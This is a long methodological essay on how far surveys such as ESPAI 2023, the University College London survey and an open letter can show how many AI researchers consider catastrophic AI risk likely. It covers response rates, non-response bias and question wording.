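An open letter has no sampling frame, so the 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* can't be converted to a percentage without knowing how many employees saw the statement and could have signed it. If that was 10,000 people, about 12% signed, and if it was 50,000, about 2% did. It's also unclear which employees to count. The signatories work at Google and Meta, where many employees have nothing to do with AI, and at newer companies such as Thinking Machines, which the 25-interview study didn't count as a frontier company.

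People who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, or agreed but worried about their jobs. The statement asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, which someone could want while putting the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, which may have made it easier for their staff to do so. If the number of people who could have signed were known, the signatures would give a minimum level of support for the statement, but not the number who hold a particular view of the probability of catastrophe.

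Lists of famous people's estimates have a similar problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists twelve, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% to the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. Ten of the twelve are at 10% or more. If each range counts as its midpoint, the median is about 20%, four times the ESPAI median. People get onto such a list by stating a number in public and being quoted, and someone who privately thinks 2% is unlikely to make the news. Grey and Segerie also warn that the twelve don't share a definition of doom and that many experts give no time frame.

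Removing Andreessen, Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin from the list doesn't help, though a writer might reasonably do so because they aren't AI researchers. The median of the remaining nine is 46%.

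## Who answered: what a low response rate allows

Fewer than one in six of the researchers the ESPAI team contacted in 2023 replied, so each ESPAI percentage describes only that minority. How well it represents the others depends on how the team recruited people and whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

### How the ESPAI team got its replies

Grace and colleagues had email addresses for 20,066 of the roughly 21,800 authors on their list. They put the addresses in random order, offered the first 1,003 people $50 or an equivalent charity donation for taking the survey, and offered the next 1,003 nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so after four days the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Most invitations went out on 15 October 2023, after an advance announcement. The team sent four reminders over the next eight days,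 and the survey closed on 24 October.

Of the 20,066 emails, 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 working addresses. The questionnaire was opened by 3,270 people, but 492 of them answered nothing. The other 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15% (2,778 out of 18,459).

The invitations described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Grace and colleagues kept them vague so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions. But the emails gave the names and affiliations of some of the team and linked to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more. The $50 payment was fairly generous for a survey that the team estimated took about 16 minutes. Someone who answers for the money is probably not answering out of concern about extinction, so the payment should have reduced bias as well as brought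 in more replies.

### Whether 15% is low

Grace, in AI Impacts' FAQ, says that ESPAI's response rate isn't unusually low. The University College London team recruited researchers in a similar way and got about 4%. Some of that team's emails may have bounced, but ESPAI's rate is still 14% when its own bounced emails are counted as non-responses. Grace also cites a 2003 analysis by Michael Hamilton, who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys and expected about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Hamilton wrote for the online survey industry two decades before ESPAI 2023, so his figures are a loose benchmark. A survey of American life scientists that Grace and colleagues mention, with a response rate of 15.7%, may be a closer comparison.

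Other fields set a higher bar. Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a long objection from a commenter called lilly. She or he pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%, and that 15% looks worse once you remember how well the survey paid. (Grace replied that an offer of $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.)

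These comparisons show that ESPAI's response rate was about typical for surveys emailed to large numbers of scientists, but that doesn't make its results accurate, because the answers can still be badly skewed.

### The widest possible range

Suppose a writer assumes nothing at all about the people who didn't reply. In ESPAI 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The respondents are 15% of the people the team reached, so the worried respondents make up 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%, of everyone. If none of the others would have given 10% or more, the true share is 6%. If all of them would have, it is 6% plus 85%, or 91%. In general, with a response rate r and a share s among respondents:

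lowest possible share = r × s

highest possible share = r × s + (1 − r)

The gap between the lowest and highest possible true share is always 1 − r, where r is the response rate, whatever the respondents said. For the University College London survey, the gap is about 96 percentage points, so without further assumptions we can learn almost nothing from the survey about the other researchers on its list. Even with a 60% response rate, if 38% of respondents were worried, the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 63%.

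The lower end, 6%, is still useful because it refutes the claim that practically no AI researchers take the risk seriously. But neither extreme is plausible. For the true share to be 6%, all 15,681 people who didn't reply would have to be unworried, although they work in the same field and publish at the same conferences as the people who did. To narrow the range, a writer has to say something about how the two groups differ.

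### How much a bias would change the figures

Suppose the official from earlier invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried. If 30% of the worried researchers reply and 10% of the others do, she gets 60 replies from worried researchers and 80 from the rest. Worried researchers then make up about 43% of her respondents, more than twice their 20% share of the people she invited.

She could correct this if she knew that worried people were three times as likely to reply. Each reply from an unworried person should count three times, which turns 80 into 240, and 60 out of 300 is 20%. If k is the number of times likelier the worried are to reply, the general formula is:

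true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

When k is 1, the two groups reply equally often and the survey gives the right share of worried people. When k is below 1, worried people are less likely to reply, so the survey understates their share. The table applies the formula to three ESPAI results. In each column, "worried" people are those whose answer met that column's threshold.

| k | At least 10% for "extremely bad" outcomes | At least 10% for extinction or similar through loss of control | At least 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes |
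| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 55% | 68% | 73% |
| 0.67 | 48% | 61% | 67% |
| 1 (as reported) | 38% | 51% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 41% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 26% | 31% |

The claim that a majority of AI researchers give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance holds only if k is below about 1.4. The 51% majority in the middle column disappears once k passes 1.06, and with 661 people answering that question, it could be sampling noise anyway.

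A survey with a 4% response rate can be more accurate than one with a 50% rate if the people who reply are more typical. A higher response rate helps by limiting how much more likely worried researchers could have been to reply than the others. If 15% reply and 38% of them are worried, worried researchers could in principle have been about 10 times as likely to reply, which would mean that every one of them did. If 60% reply and the same share are worried, they couldn't have been much more than twice as likely.

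Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, made a similar calculation in his reply to lilly. He supposed that 40% of respondents were worried and that worried people had been three times as likely to reply, which would bring the true share down to about 20% (the formula gives 18%). He thought a threefold effect was implausibly large, and that even a twofold one would surprise him, because the invitation only mentioned progress in AI. The largest differences in response rate that Grace's team had found between groups of researchers were about 1.5 to 1. Christiano reasoned that if worried and unworried people differed by about that much, 40% could really be 30% or 50%, and the formula gives the same range.

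Christiano's estimate of k is a judgement based on the sizes of effects he has seen elsewhere, and he said he had little to base it on. He also works on reducing the risk in question, so a sceptic might want more than his intuition.

### Why critics expect a bias

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published after the results came out in January 2024, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. If many people with his views also declined, k is above 1.

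Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey would attract people who get less email and people keen to be heard, and so more junior researchers. This would bias the result only if busy people's views on AI risk differ from those of people with more time.

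Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no account of how it would happen. His answers are in the total, so responding doesn't mean accepting the premise of the questions.

Two of these are complaints about the questions as well as the sample, and even a 100% response rate wouldn't fix a bad question. Three people's reactions also can't show how common such reactions were, but they do make it reasonable to ask what evidence there is about the size of k.

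### People who saw the questions

If the questions had put off unworried researchers, we would expect some of them to have started the survey and given up. But 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question, which asked when machines could replace AI researchers. So people did not skip the extinction questions in large numbers. The 100% answer rate for the question on long-run outcomes doesn't show that people were happy to answer it, because the software didn't let anyone skip it.

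In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace considers a worst case in which the 5% who left early were the least worried, and the 5% of the rest who skipped an extinction question were the next least worried. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

This leaves the 492 people who opened the questionnaire and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all 492 had answered and given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance, the 38% would have dropped to 32%. So Dietterich's reaction could have inflated the figure somewhat, but can't account for most of it unless people found out about the questions without opening the survey.

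Because each respondent saw only one version of the extinction question, critics have also complained that only a handful of people answered it. Grace replies that 95% of all respondents in 2023 answered one of the three versions. The complaint was stronger in 2022, when the two versions used that year got 149 and 162 answers. The margin of sampling error is almost eight percentage points in either direction with 162 answers, and about four with 655, the fewest for any version in 2023.

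Sampling error is a minor problem compared with non-response. The margin of error for the 2,704 people who answered the question on long-run outcomes is just under two percentage points. If worried researchers were only 10% more likely to reply than the others, the 38% figure would shift by more than two points.

### People who never opened the survey

About 97% of the people who didn't reply never opened the questionnaire, so any large bias must have arisen among them, and completion rates are weak evidence about it. Grace argues that if many people had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, others would have quit when they reached those questions. That inference is fair but indirect, because someone who has already spent ten minutes and expects $50 has a reason to finish a survey they would never have started if they had known what was in it.

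Better evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it, so people already very worried about AI didn't produce the 5% median on their own.

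This doesn't show that the sizes of the camps are right, because two groups can have the same median but very different shares of people who put the risk at 10% or more. On the extinction question, Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought a lot about the issue had a median of 9%, so if such people were more likely to reply, the share at 10% or more would be too high. Among people who have hardly thought about the issue, those with a vague sense that AI is going badly might also be slightly more likely to open an email about its future than those who find the subject silly.

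The team also asked respondents how much they had thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% said so about when such machines would arrive. Grace concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, and that a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But even if every one of the 10.3% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, removing them all would still leave 31% of the remaining respondents giving that answer. This rules out a survey dominated by enthusiasts. It can't detect a slightly higher response rate among people with a particular view, spread across thousands of researchers, and correcting for that would be enough to erase a narrow majority.

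### Comparing people who replied with people who didn't

For ESPAI 2023, the team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry replied at 61% of the average rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. (In the journal version, Grace and colleagues describe the figures for industry and women slightly differently, as each group's share among respondents relative to its share among non-respondents. Either way, roughly 9 or 10% of industry researchers replied.)

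A group's low response rate matters only if its members think differently, and most of these differences have little effect. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but only about one in ten researchers on the list was a woman, and weighting the sample to match the list would raise their share by three or four points. Even if women were 20 points less likely than men to give 10% or more, the overall share doing so would fall by less than one point. The earlier correction for Asia was also under one point, but upward.

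Mitchell was right that senior researchers were less likely to answer. If seniority is measured by citations, those who did answer held much the same views as respondents overall. According to AI Impacts, 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, among those who had worked in their field for at least 20 years.

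The comparison makes it unlikely that any trait the team measured distorts the results much. But the team couldn't look up people's opinions about AI risk, and k depends on those opinions. Two professors with the same age, sex, employer and citation count can disagree completely about extinction, and one of them may be more willing to answer a survey about it.

### Funding and reputation

Researchers might also have decided whether to answer based on the team's connections. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts has received money from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with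 its focus on existential risk. Researchers who distrust the funders might have deleted the email, and the funders might have influenced the survey itself.

On funders' influence, Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the funding goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias if the money then obliged the team to create bias. Easy funding isn't entirely reassuring, since it may be easy because funders like surveys on this subject. The team also registered its analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, which is stronger protection because it lets critics check the arithmetic, though not whether a different team would have asked different questions.

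Grace has some evidence from 2022 on the effect of recognition, when she sent invitations with several combinations of logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Some invitations had no logo. Each combination got a response rate of 8 or 9% before reminders. She says this wasn't a careful experiment. It also measured only how many people replied, so a logo could have attracted some worried researchers and put off as many sceptics without changing the total.

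In 2024 the team added a link that let people say why they didn't want to take part, and only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it. Two gave reasons connected with their views, including not wanting to encourage advocacy for slowing AI down. Twelve volunteers are too few to reliably estimate how common such reasons are, but their answers show that some sceptics stay away deliberately.

### Which claims survive

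The evidence here doesn't determine k. A threefold difference seems unlikely because the invitation didn't mention risk, the team paid everyone, and few respondents had a strong interest in the subject. It would also require about a third of all worried researchers to have replied, compared with a ninth of the others. A 1.5-fold difference is easy to believe, since traits as ordinary as working in industry had effects that large. If k is between about 0.67 and 2, then between 23% and 48% of the people on the list put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes. Researchers who are worried by that measure are therefore probably a large minority of the list, and the survey results don't narrow the range much further.

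The claim about a majority is weaker. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues write that the similar answers across questions, years, regions and types of employer appear to be "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. All those answers came from people who chose to reply. If researchers who give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were 1.4 times as likely to reply as other researchers, in every region and every year, the answers would be just as consistent, but that group would not be a majority of all AI researchers. A report can safely say that a majority of respondents gave at least 5%, but not that a majority of AI researchers would.

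Comparisons between questions are more reliable than the percentages themselves, as Christiano pointed out. The same people answered about misinformation and about loss of meaning in life, so if far more of them were worried about misinformation, that order probably holds for the field, even if both percentages are too high.

Comparisons between years need more care, because the people who reply can change. The share who gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while the proportion of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% to 95%. If unworried people had been dropping out in 2022, the higher completion rate alone would have lowered the share. The medians on the questions specifically about extinction didn't change, which is evidence against that explanation, but only 149 and 162 people had answered those questions in 2022. The ten-point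 fall could reflect a real change of opinion, a change in who finished the survey, or both.

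## What was asked: agreement, worry or probability

Surveys used to show how many AI researchers take catastrophic risk seriously give figures of 3%, about 40% and 78%. The surveys invited different people, which probably explains only part of the gap, and they also asked different kinds of question. One asked respondents for their main worry, another for a probability, and another whether they agreed with a statement. The same person could answer all three honestly and look unworried in the first but worried in the other two.

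### Agreeing with a statement

In their 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 36% agreed.

People use "plausible" for very different probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can agree that it is plausible, much as a homeowner with fire insurance thinks a fire is plausible without expecting one. Someone who puts it at 60% will also agree, while someone who puts it at 5% might disagree because they keep the word for things that could easily happen. The 36% is in effect the share of respondents whose estimate met their own threshold for "plausible".

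The people who didn't agree are just as hard to interpret. A researcher might reasonably disagree because they expect AI to do terrible damage, but less than a nuclear war would, or because they expect the damage to come from people misusing AI and not from the systems' own decisions. So it would be wrong to assume that everyone outside the 36% dismisses the risk.

ESPAI asked machine learning researchers for probabilities in the same year, and 48% gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 10% chance. If everyone thought a 10% chance made an event plausible, we would expect at least 48% to agree with Michael's statement, but 36% did. The ESPAI respondents worked in a different branch of AI, and their question had no 2100 cutoff and assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but so could some respondents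 requiring more than a 10% chance before calling an event plausible.

Writers often strengthen such results when they summarise them. Improve the News' *Survey*, a news summary of what seems to be the same finding, states in its headline that 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe. One of the opinions printed below it refers to a third of researchers "warning" of a major catastrophe and concludes that it's time for a pause. But a respondent who agreed while putting the probability at 1% might not fear the catastrophe, and agreeing with a survey statement is not the same as giving a warning.

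AAAI's poll of its members has a similar problem. The 76% who doubted that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) may think AGI is far off, or may expect it soon from a new method, so that figure doesn't measure how many are relaxed about risk. In another item that O'Donovan and colleagues report, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. Few people would object to an acceptable balance, whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or at 50%.

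Verbal answers are clearer when a survey attaches numbers to them. On some ESPAI questions about future AI systems, Grace and colleagues defined "unlikely" as 10 to 40% and "even chance" as 40 to 60%. These ranges also show how misleading it can be to group researchers by their verbal answers. A researcher who thinks AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction would tick "unlikely" on that scale, although 15% is three times the median estimate. A writer who counted only the people who said "likely" would put this researcher among the unworried.

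Citing one agreement-style question instead of another can reverse the apparent majority. ESPAI 2023 asked 671 people how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 54.7% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A writer could use this to say that most AI researchers think the fears are confused. In the same survey, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The two shares add up to 112.5%, so if both apply to the whole sample, at least one respondent in eight holds both views. The views are compatible, because a researcher can think the public worries for bad reasons and also think there are good reasons to worry.

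### Rating how much concern a scenario deserves

Grace and colleagues also showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these five:

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
| --- | --- |
| AI helps to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI helps to manipulate large-scale public opinion | 79% |
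| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

A sixth scenario also passed 50%, and each of the other five passed 30%.

Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent could rate a scenario as concerning because it seems likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which. Suppose a researcher thinks harmful misinformation is 90% likely and scores its harm at 1, and thinks an engineered pandemic is 1% likely and scores its harm at 100. Likelihood times harm is 0.9 for misinformation and 1 for the pandemic, so she could reasonably tick "substantial" for both, although she thinks misinformation is ninety times as likely. The 73% for engineered viruses and similar tools therefore doesn't mean that 73% of researchers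 expect such an attack, or even that they put its chance above 10%.

The thirty-year limit also matters. In 2023 it ran to 2053, and the survey's combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence only a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. A researcher who thought machines could disempower humanity in 2080 would have had reason to express little concern about that on this question but give a high probability on the extinction question that had no time limit.

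Respondents can rate all eleven scenarios as extreme concerns, so the scale is good for finding out which dangers researchers recognise but poor for finding out which they'd put first. Another ESPAI item has the same limit. About 70% of 1,329 respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now. The survey defined that research broadly enough to include making AI systems easier to interpret, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at zero could easily want more of it.

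### Naming one main worry

The University College London team sent invitations on 20 June 2024, followed up with two reminders, paid no one, and closed the survey on 22 July. By then 7,595 people had started it and 5,318 had finished. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started. The lower figure of about 4% includes only the 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed, all of whom had finished the survey and ticked a consent box.

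The questionnaire asked respondents to tick harms and benefits from lists, agree or disagree with statements, and answer the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The open question got 3,718 answers. The team tried sorting them with topic-modelling software, which groups texts by their vocabulary, but it didn't help, so they read and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drew up categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team refined these into 51 and assigned each answer up to three.

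Malicious use of AI came first, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, or roughly 125 people. The team described it as a fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm". O'Donovan and colleagues call this result a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

The 3.4% partly depends on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control", which covers keeping AI in line with human values, is a separate category with 4.0%, as are "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). With the 3.4%, these add up to 12.0%, which is the most that the five categories could cover together. The true total is lower if some answers fell into more than one of them, which seems likely because the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%.

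A combined figure would probably overstate the share of respondents with catastrophe in mind anyway. The example the team gives under "alignment and control" is about people using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares their interests, which needn't mean a catastrophe. On the other hand, "malicious use" could include people worried about engineered pandemics, although the example there comes from someone who says they aren't worried about rogue AI. A writer who needs that share would have to reread the answers.

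Even perfectly coded answers to the open question would only show what researchers put first. Only 4.0% of those answers were about privacy and 1.1% about training data, yet when respondents to the same survey ticked harms on a list, the use of people's data without consent was among the three they chose most often. So the low share of answers about existential risk doesn't show that the other researchers dismiss it.

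But people have read it that way. Karanam, a member of the team that ran the survey, wrote an article about it titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not". The survey shows that researchers rarely mention existential risk first, but they can be concerned about it even if it isn't their main concern.

The open question also assumes that something about AI worries the respondent. Only 1.4% wrote that nothing did, one adding that "it's just a software". Thomas Dietterich made a similar complaint about ESPAI in Scientific American, arguing that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Respondents can answer 0%, but they have no way to object to the question. An agreement scale usually offers a neutral answer, and 25% chose it when the London survey asked whether AGI is inevitable.

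### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that surveys like ESPAI, by asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe, treat them as having privileged access to the future, when their expertise is in their own field. Sociologists of technology have found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less sure about it than those one step removed. The team argues that turning researchers' views into a single forecast hides the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk, such as asking who gains and who loses.

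This is partly right, because a researcher whose main objection to AI is that it concentrates power in a few companies can't express that by giving a percentage for extinction. A report based only on probabilities would omit that view, which appeared in 3.9% of answers to the open question. The objection about privileged access, like Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, applies to using the survey as evidence of risk, not to using it to count opinions.

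The claim that probabilities hide diversity is weaker, because it is true of the median but not of the individual answers. In ESPAI 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, a fairly direct record of their uncertainty. A one-line answer about a main worry doesn't show how sure the person is, or whether they think the harm has a 2% or a 90% chance of happening.

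The open question also can't support the London team's conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind, but the result still counts somewhat against the idea that most researchers expect nothing out of the ordinary. Respondents' worries also varied with their beliefs about AGI. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%.

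### Weighing risks against benefits

The London survey also covered the balance of benefits and risks. In it, 87% of respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two balance, and 9% said the risks are greater. Those answers don't measure how many respondents are optimistic about catastrophic risk, because a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still think it has some chance of ending very badly.

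In ESPAI 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48.4% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That is 33% of all respondents, and more than half of the 57.8% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A report that split researchers into "optimists" and "people worried about catastrophe" would have to put a third of them in both groups.

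A survey by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe as more robust than ESPAI, supports this. It grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their pattern of answers about risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 20.6% were simply positive. The survey asked about social risks in general, so the 40.9% doesn't measure concern about extinction. It does show that a single question about the balance of risks and benefits can miss that many scientists see both as high.

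### How 3%, 38 to 51% and 78% can all be true

The highest of the three figures comes from a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The middle figure is the share of ESPAI 2023 respondents who gave a probability of at least 10%. It is a range because the share varies with the version of the question.

Suppose the official from earlier surveys 100 researchers and gets answers in the same proportions as before. Ten say 0%, ten say 1%, twenty say 2%, twenty say 5%, twenty say 10%, ten say 15% and ten say 50%. She then asks whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If those who put the chance of disaster at 2% or higher say yes and the rest say no, 80 of the 100 agree, while the threshold share at 10% is still 40%.

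Last, she asks each person for their main worry. Most of the people who said 10% or 15% name something they regard as nearly certain, such as job losses or a flood of false information. Of the ten who said 50%, suppose that seven also name something closer to their daily work, and three name extinction. Without anyone contradicting themselves, her three questions produce results of 3%, 40% and 80% from the same 100 people on the same afternoon.

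| What she asked | Result | What a "yes" commits the person to | Camp a hasty reader would infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is your main worry? | 3% | Putting extinction ahead of every other worry | A fringe |
| What is the probability? (share at 10% or more) | 40% | A chance of at least one in ten | A large minority |
| Should researchers be concerned? | 80% | Thinking the risk deserves some of the field's attention | Near-consensus |

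The invented answers show that the real figures are compatible, but they are not evidence that real researchers reason this way. The surveys also sampled different people, and 111 respondents are too few to give a precise percentage. "Catastrophic risks" in the 78% question is broader than extinction, so someone concerned about AI-designed viruses could agree without fearing that AI will escape human control. If the same people had answered all three questions, the figures would probably change somewhat, but they would still be far apart.

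There is some evidence that researchers separate importance from priority. ESPAI respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, in which an advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many of them would presumably have told the London team that they worried most about something else.

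The threshold share comes closest to measuring how many researchers hold each view of catastrophic risk, because that is a question about belief. The 3% reflects what researchers mention first, which would be more useful to a government deciding what to consult them on. The 78% is evidence that few experts think the subject is a waste of their colleagues' time. A writer can cite either figure alongside the threshold share if they say what it measures, but neither can replace it as an estimate of the size of the worried camp.

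### Whether AI should go faster or slower

Surveys have also asked about the speed of AI development. Sandle reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, while ESPAI 2023 found that 34.7% preferred slower progress. These results don't establish that support for slowing AI grew over those three years, because the newer survey's sample, response rate and wording remain unknown, and each could produce much of the difference.

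ESPAI asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Of those who answered, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". Slightly more people chose faster progress than slower.

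More than a quarter of respondents chose the middle option. If a survey offered only "slow down or stop" and "carry on", and 57% of these people chose to slow down, ESPAI's 34.7% would become a majority without anyone changing their mind.

The current speed also changes over time. A researcher who was happy with the pace of October 2023 and thinks AI now moves much faster would answer "slower" today, even though the pace they want hasn't changed. "Frontier AI development" refers to the work of a few companies, while ESPAI asked about global progress in AI as a whole. An academic might want those companies to slow down and everyone else to speed up.

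ESPAI's instruction to assume that all projects change speed equally probably had the opposite effect, raising support for slower progress. It removed the common objection that less careful competitors would get ahead. If the 2026 questionnaire had no such assumption, its majority is more striking than it looks. ESPAI also asked how respondents felt, and someone might feel better about slower progress but oppose government enforcement of it.

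In 2024, the London team asked respondents whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew, about four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. Those who disagreed include anyone content with the current speed, so this result can't fill the gap between the other two surveys.

Opinion may well have moved too. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported for the Associated Press in September that several leading AI executives had voiced support for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a detailed plan, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed pacing development, while other technology leaders objected to the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had made a milder request in July. Researchers who answered a survey that autumn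 had heard the case for slowing down from the heads of the companies, which may have persuaded some and made others feel freer to say what they already thought.

To tell whether opinions changed or only the question did, a new survey would have to put ESPAI's 2023 wording to authors at the same venues. Even a real shift in opinion would be weak evidence of how many researchers hold each view on catastrophe, because people can want AI to slow down over jobs, copyright or electricity use, and others who put the risk of extinction at 10% may think the benefits justify moving fast.

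## How the wording of a probability question moves the answer

Asking for a probability comes closest to measuring what researchers believe about catastrophe, but in ESPAI 2023, changing a few words in the question changed the answers. Some of the answers differed in a direction that no consistent set of beliefs could produce.

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction-level outcomes in four ways. Early in the survey, everyone got the long-run question, which asked "how probable you find the following kinds of impact" and had them divide 100% among five kinds. At the end, each person got one of three more direct questions at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differed only in the cause and the time limit.

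| Version | Wording that sets it apart | Number answering | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run impact | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five shares adding to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| General | "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
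| Time limit | The general wording, plus "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

### A part that came out larger than the whole

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Someone could also use an obedient AI system to design a virus. Extinction from AI advances in general must therefore be at least as likely as extinction from loss of control, yet the answers from people asked about loss of control had a higher median and mean.

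Each question went to a different, randomly assigned group, so the two groups' views should have been much the same. The 3.2-point gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

One possible explanation is that naming a mechanism makes an event easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Another is that some respondents may have misread "human inability to control" AI as a condition to assume, and a person who thinks loss of control unlikely might still think it would probably be fatal. The survey data don't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one,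 some of the 5% and 10% answers depended on the question's wording, so a writer shouldn't present them as beliefs that researchers already held.

The doubling of the median also makes the difference look larger than it is. So narrow a majority answered 10% or above that the median would have dropped below 10% if ten of those respondents had answered 5% instead.

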